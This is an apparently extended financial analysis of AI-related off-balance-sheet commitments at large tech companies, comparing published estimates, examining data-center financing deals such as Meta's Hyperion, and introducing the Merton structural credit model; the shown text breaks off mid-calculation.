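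Microsoft seems to have added little or no bond debt. It mentions lower debt repayments, larger share buybacks and larger dividends when explaining how its financing changed over the year, but it doesn't mention new bonds.

If Microsoft's debt stayed level, these three companies' combined debt rose 57 percent, from roughly $160 billion to $252 billion. For Allianz's figure to be right, the other five must then have increased theirs by more than 86 percent. Alphabet raised $25 billion in November 2025 and sold a 100-year bond in February 2026. IESE counts about $90 billion of bond sales by hyperscalers in the last four months of 2025 and another $152 billion in 2026 through mid-May.

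These figures make a large increase in debt very likely, though they do not confirm the exact figure of 86 percent. Bond sales are also a gross measure. A company that sells $10 billion of bonds to repay $10 billion of old ones owes no more than before.

### Which total the credit models used

Allianz writes that off-balance-sheet commitments raise the companies' debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average. This figure can be used to test which of its totals went into the models. If the commitments equal 150 percent of debt, dividing them by 1.5 gives the debt. Since debt rose 86 percent in a year, dividing that result by 1.86 gives the debt a year earlier, and the difference between the two is the new borrowing.

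| | With $1 trillion of commitments | With $2.6 trillion of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in mid-2026 | $667 billion | $1,733 billion |
| Debt in mid-2025 | $358 billion | $932 billion |
| Increase over the year | $308 billion | $801 billion |

The bond sales IESE lists add up to $242 billion. The list leaves out the first two months and the last few weeks of the period, as well as borrowers that are not hyperscalers, so an increase of $308 billion is reasonable. An increase of $801 billion would be more than three times the listed bond sales.

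The debt levels in the table support the same conclusion. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owed about $252 billion. If all eight companies owed $1,733 billion, the other five would average almost $300 billion each, more than twice Oracle's debt. If the total were $667 billion, those five would average $83 billion each, about the same as Meta's debt.

This test assumes that the 150 percent compares total commitments with total debt. "On average" could also mean that Allianz calculated a percentage for each company and took a simple average, which can give a very different answer. Suppose one company has $100 billion of debt and $50 billion of commitments, and another has $10 billion of debt and $30 billion of commitments. Their debt burdens rise by 50 percent and 300 percent, so the simple average is 175 percent. But their combined commitments of $80 billion are 73 percent of their combined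 debt of $110 billion.

If the 150 percent is a simple average, the group's total debt can't be calculated from it, so the figures in the table would not follow. A separate check on Meta avoids this problem. Allianz reports that Meta's effective debt burden "roughly quadruples" once the off-balance-sheet items are included. Adding the $279.0 billion of future leases to Meta's $83.7 billion of long-term debt multiplies the debt by 4.3, which fits that description well, while adding all $628.3 billion of commitments multiplies it by 8.5.

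Allianz also reports a rough quadrupling for Microsoft, but the match is less clear. Adding only future leases to Microsoft's $46.1 billion of bonds would bring the total to about eight times that amount, and adding all its commitments would bring it to 13 times. The multiple is closer to four if Allianz's starting point includes leases already on the balance sheet, which were worth perhaps $92 billion in mid-2026, judging by the previous year's ratio of liabilities to payments. From that higher base, future leases raise the debt to 3.4 times its starting level and all commitments raise it to five times, so Microsoft's figures don't show which interpretation is right.

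The match for Meta would also change if Allianz included existing leases in Meta's debt. But for all of Meta's commitments to quadruple its debt, Meta would need about $209 billion of recognized debt, including some $126 billion of leases in use. Those leases would exceed Microsoft's, even though Microsoft runs a large public cloud.

Allianz's own wording supports the smaller total. It describes one of its stress tests as recognizing leases "equivalent to 150% of debt", the same percentage it gives elsewhere for all off-balance-sheet debt. Most likely, the models added mainly leases, or a total not far above $1 trillion, and the $2.6 trillion also includes purchases that the models left out. This is an inference from published figures, and a breakdown by company could prove it wrong.

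In its press release, ACREDIA puts the commitments at $2.6 trillion and says that fully including them raises the debt burden by almost 150 percent. Adding $2.6 trillion to $667 billion of debt would raise the burden by 390 percent, so if both of ACREDIA's figures are correct, they come from two different counts. There is a good case for leaving many of the purchases out of a debt model, since most of Microsoft's are due within a year. But the fall of one to two notches in credit quality would then be the estimated effect of a smaller total than the $2.6 trillion in the headline.

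## How other counts compare

At least seven other counts of these commitments came out in 2026, ranging from $662 billion to more than $4 trillion. The credit rating agency Moody's published one in February and another in September. The second came to about $2.8 trillion according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026), more than four times the first. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a count in July, which Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* summarizes. KBRA (2026), another credit rating agency, published one in August. The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England published theirs within two weeks of each other in November, with the Federal Reserve first. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the ECB's figure in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom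 and subprime bubbles'*, and Faisal (2026) reports the Bank of England's in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

| Publisher, month in 2026 | Date of the data | Companies | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February | End of 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | All leases | $969 billion |
| Moody's, February | End of 2025 | The same five | Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion |
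| Nikkei, July | Probably March 2026 | The same five | Leases not yet commenced and other long-term contracts | $1.65 trillion |
| KBRA, August | Probably mid-2026 | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, purchases, construction, guarantees | About $3.2 trillion |
| Allianz Trade, September | Mid-2026 | Five or eight | Data centers, power, AI infrastructure | About $2.6 trillion |
| Moody's, September | Probably mid-2026 | The five | Leases not yet commenced, purchases, guarantees | About $2.8 trillion |
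| Federal Reserve, November | Mid-2026 | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases not yet commenced, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | More than $3 trillion |
| ECB, November | Mid-2026 | The Federal Reserve's seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | More than $4 trillion |
| Bank of England, November | 2026 | The five and SpaceX | Recognized debt, leases, purchases, guarantees, backup commitments | Just over $4 trillion |

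The smallest figure, $662 billion, covers only leases at the end of 2025. Adding purchases and guarantees raises it to $1.24 trillion, and using mid-2026 data raises it to $2.8 trillion. Including two chip companies, Nvidia and Broadcom, takes the total past $3 trillion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, probably accounts for most of the remaining difference from the ECB's figure.

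### Leases alone or every contract

In February, Moody's counted only leases, which came to $969 billion. About $307 billion of that was for buildings the companies were already using, so only the remaining $662 billion was off the balance sheet.

The same two analysts, David Gonzales and Alastair Drake, wrote the September report and widened the count. For comparison, they gave the previous year's figures of $662 billion in leases, $528 billion in purchase commitments and $51 billion in guarantees. The lease figure is from the end of 2025, so the other two presumably are too. Together they total $1.24 trillion, nearly double the figure for leases alone at the same companies.

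The additional contracts differ in kind, and KBRA recommends analyzing three groups separately: fixed obligations that resemble debt, commitments to buy supplies or capacity, and support that a company pays only if someone else fails. The cash each one will require depends on its timing, demand and whether the buyer can cancel. Some of the purchases, such as content, have little to do with AI infrastructure. Alphabet alone had $707.0 billion of supply, energy and content contracts in mid-2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

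### Half a year of new contracts

The date of a count matters more than anything else in the table. Total commitments at the five companies grew by a factor of about 2.3 between the two Moody's counts, apparently in only six months.

| Five companies, according to Moody's | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion | About $1.09 trillion | 1.7 |
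| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion | 3.0 |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion | 2.7 |
| Total | $1.24 trillion | About $2.8 trillion | 2.3 |

All-Weather Media gives the mid-2026 leases only as more than $1 trillion, so the table's figure for them is $2.8 trillion minus the other two items. Purchases account for two-thirds of the increase in the total. Their share rose from 43 to 56 percent, while that of leases fell from 53 to 39 percent. If other companies' purchases fall due as quickly as Microsoft's, this makes the growth a little less alarming for a bondholder than it looks from the headline. Moody's also points out that some of the commitments will never turn into cash payments.

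Nikkei's $1.65 trillion fits between the two. Tom's Hardware gives Nikkei's figure for Meta as $420 billion, which matches the $420.6 billion of leases and other contracts in Meta's accounts for March. Nikkei seems to have used filings from the spring and left out Meta's $28 billion guarantee in Louisiana. Most of the difference between the $1.65 trillion reported in July and the $2.8 trillion reported in September came from one quarter of new contracts.

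Even the mid-2026 counts were soon out of date. On August 17, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a data-center campus in Ohio. Including it would raise a seven-company total by 3 percent and nearly double the guarantees in that total.

### The list of companies

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from the filings closest to June 30 and got $3.18 trillion. This consisted of $1.14 trillion in leases that had not yet started, $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion in guarantees. Nvidia had $279 billion of the supply contracts and $3.5 billion of the guarantees, and Broadcom had another $29 billion of the guarantees. Adding only these Nvidia and Broadcom amounts to Moody's count of five companies gives about $3.11 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors read the bars in the Federal Reserve's chart as adding up to about $3.07 trillion, and KBRA's total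 is about $3.2 trillion.

Three counts of the same seven companies are within about 4 percent of one another. They all rely on the same filings, so their agreement is a check on the addition, not independent evidence of how much cash the companies will have to pay. The figures for guarantees differ more. Cape Fear Advisors found $83 billion at Alphabet, Meta and Oracle and listed none for Amazon or Microsoft, while Moody's has $137 billion for those five companies. The two must define a guarantee differently or use different dates.

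The ECB counted the same seven companies as the Federal Reserve, plus Anthropic. If both central banks counted the seven companies' commitments the same way, Anthropic would have more than $900 billion of commitments. That is conceivable, since Anthropic gets its computing from other companies, including Amazon and Alphabet. But Lichtenberg notes that the two central banks used different methods, so Anthropic may not account for the entire difference between their totals.

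The Bank of England's total is almost the same as the ECB's but, unlike the ECB's, includes debt the companies have already issued. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve expects recognized debt at the seven companies in the Fed's count to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. If the Bank of England's six companies have roughly that much debt, their off-balance-sheet commitments would be a little over $3.2 trillion, about $400 billion more than Moody's figure for five of the six. SpaceX's contracts could explain part of the gap, and so could leases already in use if the Bank of England counted them.

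All these lists leave out most of the smaller companies that rent, build or finance data centers. Mark Habib, who heads digital infrastructure at the rating agency S&P, said in October that financing linked to data centers and smaller AI firms may create obligations that S&P does not capture. The agency has not estimated their size, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

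### Undiscounted sums and maximums

The publishers appear to have added up future payments at face value, so discounting doesn't explain much of the spread. Moody's and the Federal Reserve describe their figures as undiscounted, KBRA calls its total gross, and Nikkei's figure for Meta is the undiscounted one from Meta's accounts. If the ECB did discount, its face-value total would be even further above the others.

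Discounting these totals to present value matters when comparing them with debt, or adding debt to them as the Bank of England does. If the Federal Reserve's $3.07 trillion total had the same mix and timing as Microsoft's commitments, its present value would be about $2.4 trillion.

Guarantees need a different correction. Barr described the Federal Reserve's total as a "potential maximum nominal value", so it counts each guarantee at the most the company could pay. In Louisiana, Meta has an initial rent commitment of about $12.3 billion and a $28 billion guarantee on the same buildings, which add up to about $40.3 billion. Meta would pay that much only if it left when the first leases ended and the buildings were then worth nothing. Cape Fear Advisors is right that adding the two is not double counting, because Meta could owe both. But the Federal Reserve's total combines this worst case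 with chip orders that the buyers fully expect to pay for.

The publishers also divide by different measures of debt. Moody's calculated in February that the $662 billion equaled 113 percent of the five companies' adjusted debt, which puts that debt at about $586 billion. Nikkei's ratio was similar, at 122 percent, but it divided $1.65 trillion of commitments by $1.35 trillion of what Tom's Hardware calls recorded debt. Nikkei must have included much more than bonds, because its debt figure for Meta is $140 billion, and Meta's long-term debt in March was only about $59 billion. With Moody's measure of debt, Nikkei's ratio would have been around 280 percent. Neither percentage can be compared with Allianz's 150 percent without checking what each numerator and denominator includes.

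### Counting one chain of spending twice

Companies on these lists buy from one another. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB calls AI financing opaque, partly because of interlinked ownership and mutual purchasing commitments. The Bank of England notes that a large company can be an investor, a customer and a supplier at the same time, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

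Purchases between companies in the same group inflate the group's total, as in the example of Meta and Oracle. Suppose Anthropic agrees to buy $20 billion of computing from Alphabet. To provide it, Alphabet orders $12 billion of chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom reserves $7 billion of production at a factory owned by a company that none of the counts include.

| List | Contracts counted | Gross total | Owed to companies off the list |
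|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's five | Alphabet's | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Federal Reserve's seven | Alphabet's and Broadcom's | $19 billion | $7 billion |
| ECB's eight | All three | $39 billion | $7 billion |

As the list of companies gets longer, the gross total more than triples, while the amount the group owes to outsiders falls. Alphabet's bondholders still need to know about its whole $12 billion, but measuring how much the industry has promised to the rest of the economy requires subtracting contracts inside the group.

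The Federal Reserve does not seem to have subtracted much. Cape Fear Advisors simply added up the filings, and its total was only about $110 billion higher than the Fed's, a gap that small differences in definition could produce.

The overlap in Moody's count is probably modest. Meta is the most obvious customer among the five companies. Its non-lease contracts total $349.3 billion, about 12 percent of the $2.8 trillion, and only some of that goes to the other four. Adding Nvidia and Broadcom creates more overlap, because they order components and production to fill the hyperscalers' orders. The ECB's total is the most prone to overlap, because Amazon, Alphabet and Broadcom all supply Anthropic. Much of the extra trillion could be commitments between companies on the list.

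Guarantees can cause true double counting if a list includes both the rent and the guarantee of that rent, since the landlord can collect the payment only once. At the Ohio campus, OpenAI is due to pay rent, and Nvidia has guaranteed payment if the tenant becomes insolvent or defaults. None of the lists in the table currently includes OpenAI, so a count that included Nvidia's guarantee would not also include the rent. A publisher that added OpenAI would have to leave out either the rent or the guarantee.

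Chipmakers also promise lenders a minimum value for the chips that AI companies borrow to buy and use as collateral, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report. The chipmaker often owns shares in the buyer too. The same chips then add to the buyer's commitments when it orders them and to the chipmaker's when it guarantees their value.

### Growth, and how Allianz Trade's figure fits

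The two rating agencies' series are the best evidence on growth, because each compares the same companies over time. Moody's puts its five companies' commitments at $350 billion in 2023, $1.24 trillion at the end of 2025 and $2.8 trillion in its latest count. KBRA puts its seven companies' commitments at $575 billion at the end of 2024 and about $3.2 trillion now, a 5.6-fold increase in roughly 18 months. At a constant rate, that would mean tripling every year, but the Moody's figures suggest that growth was fastest in 2026.

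Allianz Trade's 4.5-fold increase in a year is faster than KBRA's average, but the other counts make it believable. Excluding guarantees makes the Moody's figures roughly comparable to Nikkei's, so they can all be put in one sequence.

| Date | Publisher | Leases and purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Allianz Trade | $0.57 trillion |
| End of 2025 | Moody's | $1.19 trillion |
| March 2026 | Nikkei | $1.65 trillion |
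| Mid-2026 | Moody's | About $2.66 trillion |
| Mid-2026 | Allianz Trade | About $2.6 trillion |

The commitments roughly double every six months. Allianz Trade's starting figure fits this pattern well, though it could not be confirmed from the companies' own filings. It is also consistent with KBRA's figure of $575 billion for the end of 2024, because KBRA counts two more companies.

The sequence works only if Allianz Trade counted five companies, as the Dutch article says. With Nvidia's $279 billion, the mid-2026 total would be about $2.94 trillion before adding anything for Apple or SpaceX, so a count of all eight companies should have been at least $300 billion higher than Allianz Trade's. The figures for individual companies also suggest a count of five. Subtracting Microsoft and Meta leaves $1.41 trillion of Allianz Trade's total. Subtracting Alphabet's purchases ($707 billion) and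 Oracle's commitments ($273 billion, by Nikkei's count) then leaves $430 billion for Amazon and for Alphabet's leases, which is reasonable. If Nvidia is included, only $151 billion is left for those two items and everything Apple and SpaceX have signed.

The press releases that attribute the $2.6 trillion to eight companies are therefore probably wrong about which companies were counted, though not about the amount. Without a breakdown by company, however, it remains possible that Allianz Trade did count all eight but left out several hundred billion dollars of contracts unrelated to AI, such as Alphabet's content deals.

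Allianz's smaller figure of more than $1 trillion also closely matches estimates from Moody's and the Federal Reserve, which both put leases not yet commenced at more than $1 trillion in mid-2026. This supports the inference that Allianz's credit models added mainly leases. Barr's forecast supports it too. He expects recognized debt at a similar group of companies to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, far below the $1.7 trillion that the larger total would imply for mid-2026. For both figures to hold, Apple and SpaceX, which are not in his group, would have to owe most of the difference.

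## How individual data-center deals divide the risk

Two contracts that add the same amount to a total like Allianz Trade's can leave lenders with very different risks. Those risks depend largely on who pays if a building is late, the tenant leaves, or nobody else wants the site. The best-documented example is Hyperion, Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

### Hyperion's owners and lenders

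Meta started building Hyperion in December 2024 as its sole owner. In October 2025 it turned the project into a joint venture, keeping 20 percent while funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, took 80 percent. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed most of the money. It issued $27.3 billion of bonds for a campus of 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). Beignet owns another company, Laidley, which will own the finished campus, according to findvalue23's *Study*.

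Meta contributed the land and the half-built site. High Yield Harry reports in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* that Blue Owl put in about $7 billion of cash and Meta received a $3 billion payout at closing. Only about $2.5 billion of Blue Owl's contribution was its own equity, so the rest presumably came from the bonds.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, uses Hyperion to show how such deals raise the debt on a single site while the tech company's own debt stays low. Beignet's bonds equal about 90 percent of the project's value, so if the campus lost a tenth of its value, the owners' stake would be worth almost nothing. At the end of 2025, debt was 25 percent of Meta's own capital at book value and 4 percent at market value, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft.

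The bonds seem to pay for the buildings but not the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At those rates, Hyperion's buildings and power would cost $26.8 billion, very close to what Beignet borrowed, and its equipment another $58 billion. Buildings last much longer than chips, so if the debt pays for buildings, Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) oversimplifies when it criticizes such deals for financing five-year assets with 25-year debt. But a specialized building is worth little unless someone is willing to keep refilling it with new chips.

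S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. They pay 6.58 percent interest, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) puts the extra interest at $5.7 billion over the bonds' life, which Meta ultimately pays through its rent. After the sale, investors bid the price up from 100 to 110, which cut the yield to 5.68 percent. Most of the extra interest therefore seems to reflect a low initial price that benefited the first buyers, rather than a lasting cost of the structure.

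### What happens if Meta stays

Meta is due to start paying rent on June 1, 2029. Meta still owes the full rent if construction runs late, though it receives credits that it can recover gradually. It also pays for cost overruns above 105 percent of the budget, except those caused by events outside anyone's control, such as a natural disaster. It can't end the lease during construction. Beignet keeps the unspent bond proceeds in US government securities that mature in step with the construction schedule.

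Meta has five successive four-year leases, which together run to 2049. If it renews every time, its rent passes through the venture to Beignet, which pays the bondholders interest and gradually repays the principal. The venture's owners share anything left over, and they should own the campus free of this debt when the bonds mature in 2049.

At Hyperion, Beignet would have $1.12 in cash for every $1 of interest and principal due. This ratio, called the debt service coverage ratio, comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper, as cited in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026).

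Repaying $27.3 billion in equal yearly installments over 20 years at 6.58 percent would take about $2.5 billion a year. At a ratio of 1.12, Beignet would have about $2.8 billion a year to cover those payments, leaving $300 million to spare. Meta's first four years of rent total $12.3 billion, an average of $3.1 billion a year, which is enough to supply that cash even after some running costs. The cash could fall by 10.7 percent before Beignet was short. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, 许's Chinese summary of a podcast about the paper, gives the ratio as about 1.15, which would allow a fall of 13 percent.

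This small margin is reasonable while the lease lasts, because Meta's rent does not fall when demand for AI does. Schmedders calls it "wafer-thin", which it would be for a toll road, whose income varies with traffic. A rating announcement on Business Wire gives nearly the same ratio, an average of 1.14, for another set of lease-backed notes. The ratio doesn't reflect that the tenants' existing leases are enough to repay those notes, whereas Beignet's bondholders need Meta to renew four times or pay out on its guarantee.

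### What happens if Meta leaves

Meta can leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and can give up part of the campus and keep the rest. The venture then puts that part up for sale. If it sells for less than the guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

If Beignet repaid its debt in equal yearly installments, it would still owe about $24.2 billion in 2033. The table assumes that Meta gives up the whole campus that year and that the guaranteed minimum is then $25 billion.

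| Sale price in 2033 | Meta pays under the guarantee | Bondholders receive | Owners share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | $24.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $24.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Nothing | $25 billion | $24.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

The bondholders get their money back in every row of the table, as long as Meta pays. Meta bears nearly all the loss from a low price but would receive only a fifth of the owners' share from a high one. Most of the residual value risk at Hyperion therefore stays with Meta, although Capacity writes that the outside partner carries that risk in Meta's deals. For Meta, leaving a worthless campus would be like paying off the whole loan early and getting nothing for it.

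High Yield Harry is more worried about the lenders, and argues that they would lose money if AI technology quickly made the campus obsolete, while Meta would be relatively protected. The guarantee should prevent this, because Meta's payment rises as the sale price falls. The lenders' remaining risk is that Meta can't pay or disputes the amount. An independent consultant will assess the market value, which is difficult for a specialized campus in a slump.

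The guarantee covers departures in the first 16 years, through 2045. By then the debt would be down to about $8.5 billion, and Meta either leaves with the guarantee still in force or commits to four more years of rent. If that rent covers the remaining debt, the end of the guarantee does not leave a gap in coverage.

None of this protects people outside the venture. The Louisiana Public Service Commission is due to vote in December 2026 on the utility Entergy's plan to power Hyperion. *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?* (Alford and Jacobs, 2026) reports growing opposition to the plan from landowners and environmentalists. The $50 billion in the title covers much more than the joint venture. Meta is expanding Hyperion to 5 gigawatts and owns the expansion alone, according to Quartz (2026).

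### El Paso, a near copy at a higher price

Meta used almost the same structure in July 2026 for a campus in El Paso, Texas, which is due to open in 2028. BlackRock's funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta contributed about $2.3 billion of land and unfinished construction, and BlackRock contributed $4.9 billion in cash, some of it borrowed, according to FI Desk's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*.

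The borrower is Sopaipilla Investor, a holding company owned by BlackRock. Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026) reported that the company planned to sell $12.3 billion of bonds maturing in November 2048; it ended up selling $12.5 billion. It also expected to raise $1.3 billion of equity, so debt again makes up about 90 percent of the funding. At Van Nieuwerburgh's rates, the buildings and power supply for a 960-megawatt campus would cost $12.5 billion, so these bonds also don't seem to pay for the chips.

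S&P gave the bonds a preliminary rating of A+ because Meta takes on so much of the risk during both construction and operation. It kept them one notch below Meta because of "the absence of a direct asset pledge". The bondholders have a claim on a holding company, not a mortgage on the campus. The rating agency Fitch expected to rate the bonds one notch higher, at AA-.

Investors wanted yields above 7 percent, compared with 6.58 percent for Hyperion nine months earlier, although the campus and its tenant were much the same. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said these partnerships give the company "flexibility to evaluate every four years what our ongoing compute needs are". On $12.5 billion, the higher yield raised the price of that flexibility by more than $50 million a year at first.

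### Oracle's developers wait for their rent

Oracle rents many of its data centers from developers that own the sites and borrow to build them. In Abilene, Texas, Blue Owl owns the site with two partners, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure. According to High Yield Harry, lenders led by JPMorgan provided $7.1 billion for a $15 billion expansion, the owners put in about $5 billion, and additional debt covered the rest. Oracle signed a 15-year lease and sells the computing power to OpenAI.

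At Abilene, Oracle pays no rent until the owners deliver the buildings with working utilities. If a transformer arrives a year late, the owners have to cover a year's interest without that rent. At Hyperion, Meta would pay rent during the same delay. The Abilene lenders can't pursue Oracle for the loan, but they have a claim on the land, the buildings and, by High Yield Harry's account, 400,000 Nvidia chips.

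Once the buildings are ready, the lenders at Abilene have Oracle's commitment to pay rent for 15 years, whereas Beignet's bondholders have only a four-year commitment from Meta. But Oracle is a weaker company than Meta, and S&P rates it BBB-, one notch above junk. This may be why the owners provided a third of the money at Abilene, compared with a tenth at Hyperion.

Oracle also bears the risk that OpenAI will stop buying capacity before Oracle's leases end. By the end of 2025, Oracle had signed $248 billion of data-center leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its $300 billion contract with OpenAI lasts only five. If those leases average 17 years and the rent is level, about $175 billion of it is due after the first five years. OpenAI or other customers may well pay for that capacity, but Oracle owes the rent even if they don't.

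Other developers have borrowed for shorter periods. Vantage Data Centers arranged $38 billion of loans for Oracle sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The loans run for four years with two possible one-year extensions, so Vantage will probably have to refinance them long before Oracle's leases end. If lenders have become more cautious by then and charge higher interest, Vantage will have to pay it unless its lease passes the cost on to Oracle.

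### Microsoft's suppliers borrow against its contracts

Microsoft also buys computing from smaller cloud companies, which borrow to buy chips. PYMNTS's *The AI Boom's Second Act* reports that one of them, Nebius, has a $19.4 billion contract with Microsoft and planned to fund the work with its own cash flow and debt. Another, CoreWeave, got about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft.

The amount CoreWeave can borrow against a contract depends on the customer's credit rating. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found two loan documents that let CoreWeave borrow up to 90 cents per dollar of a contract with an investment-grade customer, but only 75 cents with any other customer. Against a $10 billion contract, it could borrow up to $9 billion if the customer were Microsoft and $7.5 billion if it were OpenAI.

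The customer's payments go into an account for that deal and are used to repay the deal's loan before any cash reaches CoreWeave's parent company. This makes the loans much safer than CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. In November the company expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan of this kind, reportedly backed by a contract with Meta, while some of its unsecured bonds had yielded about 15 percent in October.

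However, under CoreWeave's filed contracts, a customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). If CoreWeave fails to deliver, the customer may be able to stop paying, which would leave the lenders with used chips. Under one of the loans, the repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer's contract weakens, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

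Schmedders adds that one CoreWeave loan runs about two years longer than the average contract behind it. To repay that loan, CoreWeave will need renewals, new customers or cash from elsewhere. It has some protection from Nvidia, which agreed to buy its unsold capacity until 2032.

### What a count like Allianz's includes

A count based on the tech companies' filings includes only what each company has promised to pay. It omits the debts of landlords and suppliers, which are on other companies' balance sheets.

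| Deal | Included before the site opens or service starts | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Hyperion | $12.3 billion of rent for the first four years; perhaps the $28 billion guarantee | Beignet's $27.3 billion of bonds; rent for the 16 optional years |
| Meta, El Paso | Rent for the first lease, if Meta signed it by the date of the count | Sopaipilla's $12.5 billion of bonds; rent for later leases |
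| Oracle, Abilene | Rent for all 15 years | The owners' loans; OpenAI's payments to Oracle |
| Microsoft, CoreWeave | The minimum payments Microsoft still owes | CoreWeave's loans and its own leases |

Allianz's smaller total consists mostly of leases and purchase commitments, so it may not include Meta's guarantee. It probably leaves out El Paso entirely, because the bond sale took place in late July and Meta probably signed the lease too late for its June 30 figures.

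A count of what the tech companies owe should leave out the landlords' debt, because the rent repays that debt. Adding Beignet's bonds to Meta's rent and guarantee would count much of the same money twice. Leaving out the optional rent is a bigger problem. If Meta stays at Hyperion until 2049 and the rent doesn't change, it will pay another $49 billion that no count of signed commitments includes.

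This also makes comparisons between companies misleading. Suppose Oracle and Meta rent identical buildings for $1 billion a year each. Oracle's 15-year lease adds $15 billion to the count, while Meta's four-year lease adds $4 billion, even if Meta would have to pay billions more to leave. A credit model that counts only leases would make Oracle's commitment look almost four times as large as Meta's.

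### How common these terms are

According to Insurance Journal, officials at the Bank for International Settlements describe a common arrangement in which private investors own most of a vehicle that borrows money, while the tech company holds a minority stake and signs a long lease or a contract for capacity. The officials call this "shadow borrowing".

Hyperion's exact terms are probably less common. Debt covers 90 percent of the cost there, while Van Nieuwerburgh expects that it usually covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of data-center buildings and power infrastructure. Hyperion's first four years of rent make up only about 4 percent of Meta's leases that have not yet started, some of which run for up to 30 years. But its $28 billion guarantee is about a fifth of all the guarantees that Moody's counted at five companies. Van Nieuwerburgh thought the deal might become a template, and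 Meta, at least, has reused it in El Paso.

The deals that outsiders can examine are also not a random sample. Hyperion is well known because it was large and had a public rating, but Beignet sold its bonds privately and doesn't have to file annual reports with the SEC. Smaller deals may have worse terms for the borrower. CleanSpark, a lower-rated developer that is building a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

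Sometimes the guarantee comes from a supplier. In a deal that Chicago Booth describes, a vehicle bought chips for Anthropic to use, and their maker, Broadcom, promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt. Senior lenders accepted an interest rate close to Broadcom's own. But Broadcom would have to pay when demand for its chips was weak, so its guarantee is least reliable when lenders need it. Meta's guarantee has the same weakness, but in a milder form because Meta could still pay from its advertising income.

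In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI arranged a $20 billion deal in which the lenders had a claim on the chips but not on xAI's other assets. Investors put up $7.5 billion of equity, more than a third of the total, but the lenders still charged about 12 percent interest, nearly twice the rate on Beignet's bonds.

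## The three credit models the study used

The terms of a lease or guarantee determine who loses money on one site, but holders of Microsoft's or Oracle's ordinary bonds need to know how far the whole company's value could fall before it no longer covered the debts. Allianz estimated this with three structural models: one by the economist Robert Merton, a "KMV-inspired" one, and CreditGrades. Structural models estimate the risk of default from a company's share price, the volatility of that price and the amount the company owes.

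### Shareholders as owners of an option

Suppose a company has assets worth $100 billion and a single debt of $12.5 billion, due in five years. When the debt comes due, the shareholders keep whatever the assets are worth above $12.5 billion, or nothing if the assets are worth less than that.

A call option has the same kind of payoff. Its holder has the right, but no duty, to buy something on a set date at a fixed price, called the strike price. The shareholders in effect hold a call option on the company's assets, with the debt as the strike price. Kealhofer and Bohn (1993), in *Portfolio Management of Default Risk*, describe a lender as buying debt that cannot default and selling the borrower the right to hand over the assets instead of paying.

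Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, turned this idea into a way of pricing bonds. He assumed that the company has one debt, which pays no interest before it falls due, and that default can happen only on that date. He also assumed that the value of the assets moves without sudden jumps and with constant volatility. The value of the shares is then

E = V × N(d₁) − F × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

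where

d₂ = [ln(V/F) + (r − σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₁ = d₂ + σ√T.

E is the market value of the shares, and V is the market value of the assets. F is the debt due in T years, and r is the risk-free interest rate. The volatility of the assets, σ, is the standard deviation of their yearly return. N(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

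The distance to default, d₂, is how far the assets are expected to be above the debt after T years, on a logarithmic scale, divided by the standard deviation over the same period. The chance of default is N(−d₂).

For the company above, take a volatility of 30 percent and an interest rate of 4 percent. The distance to default is

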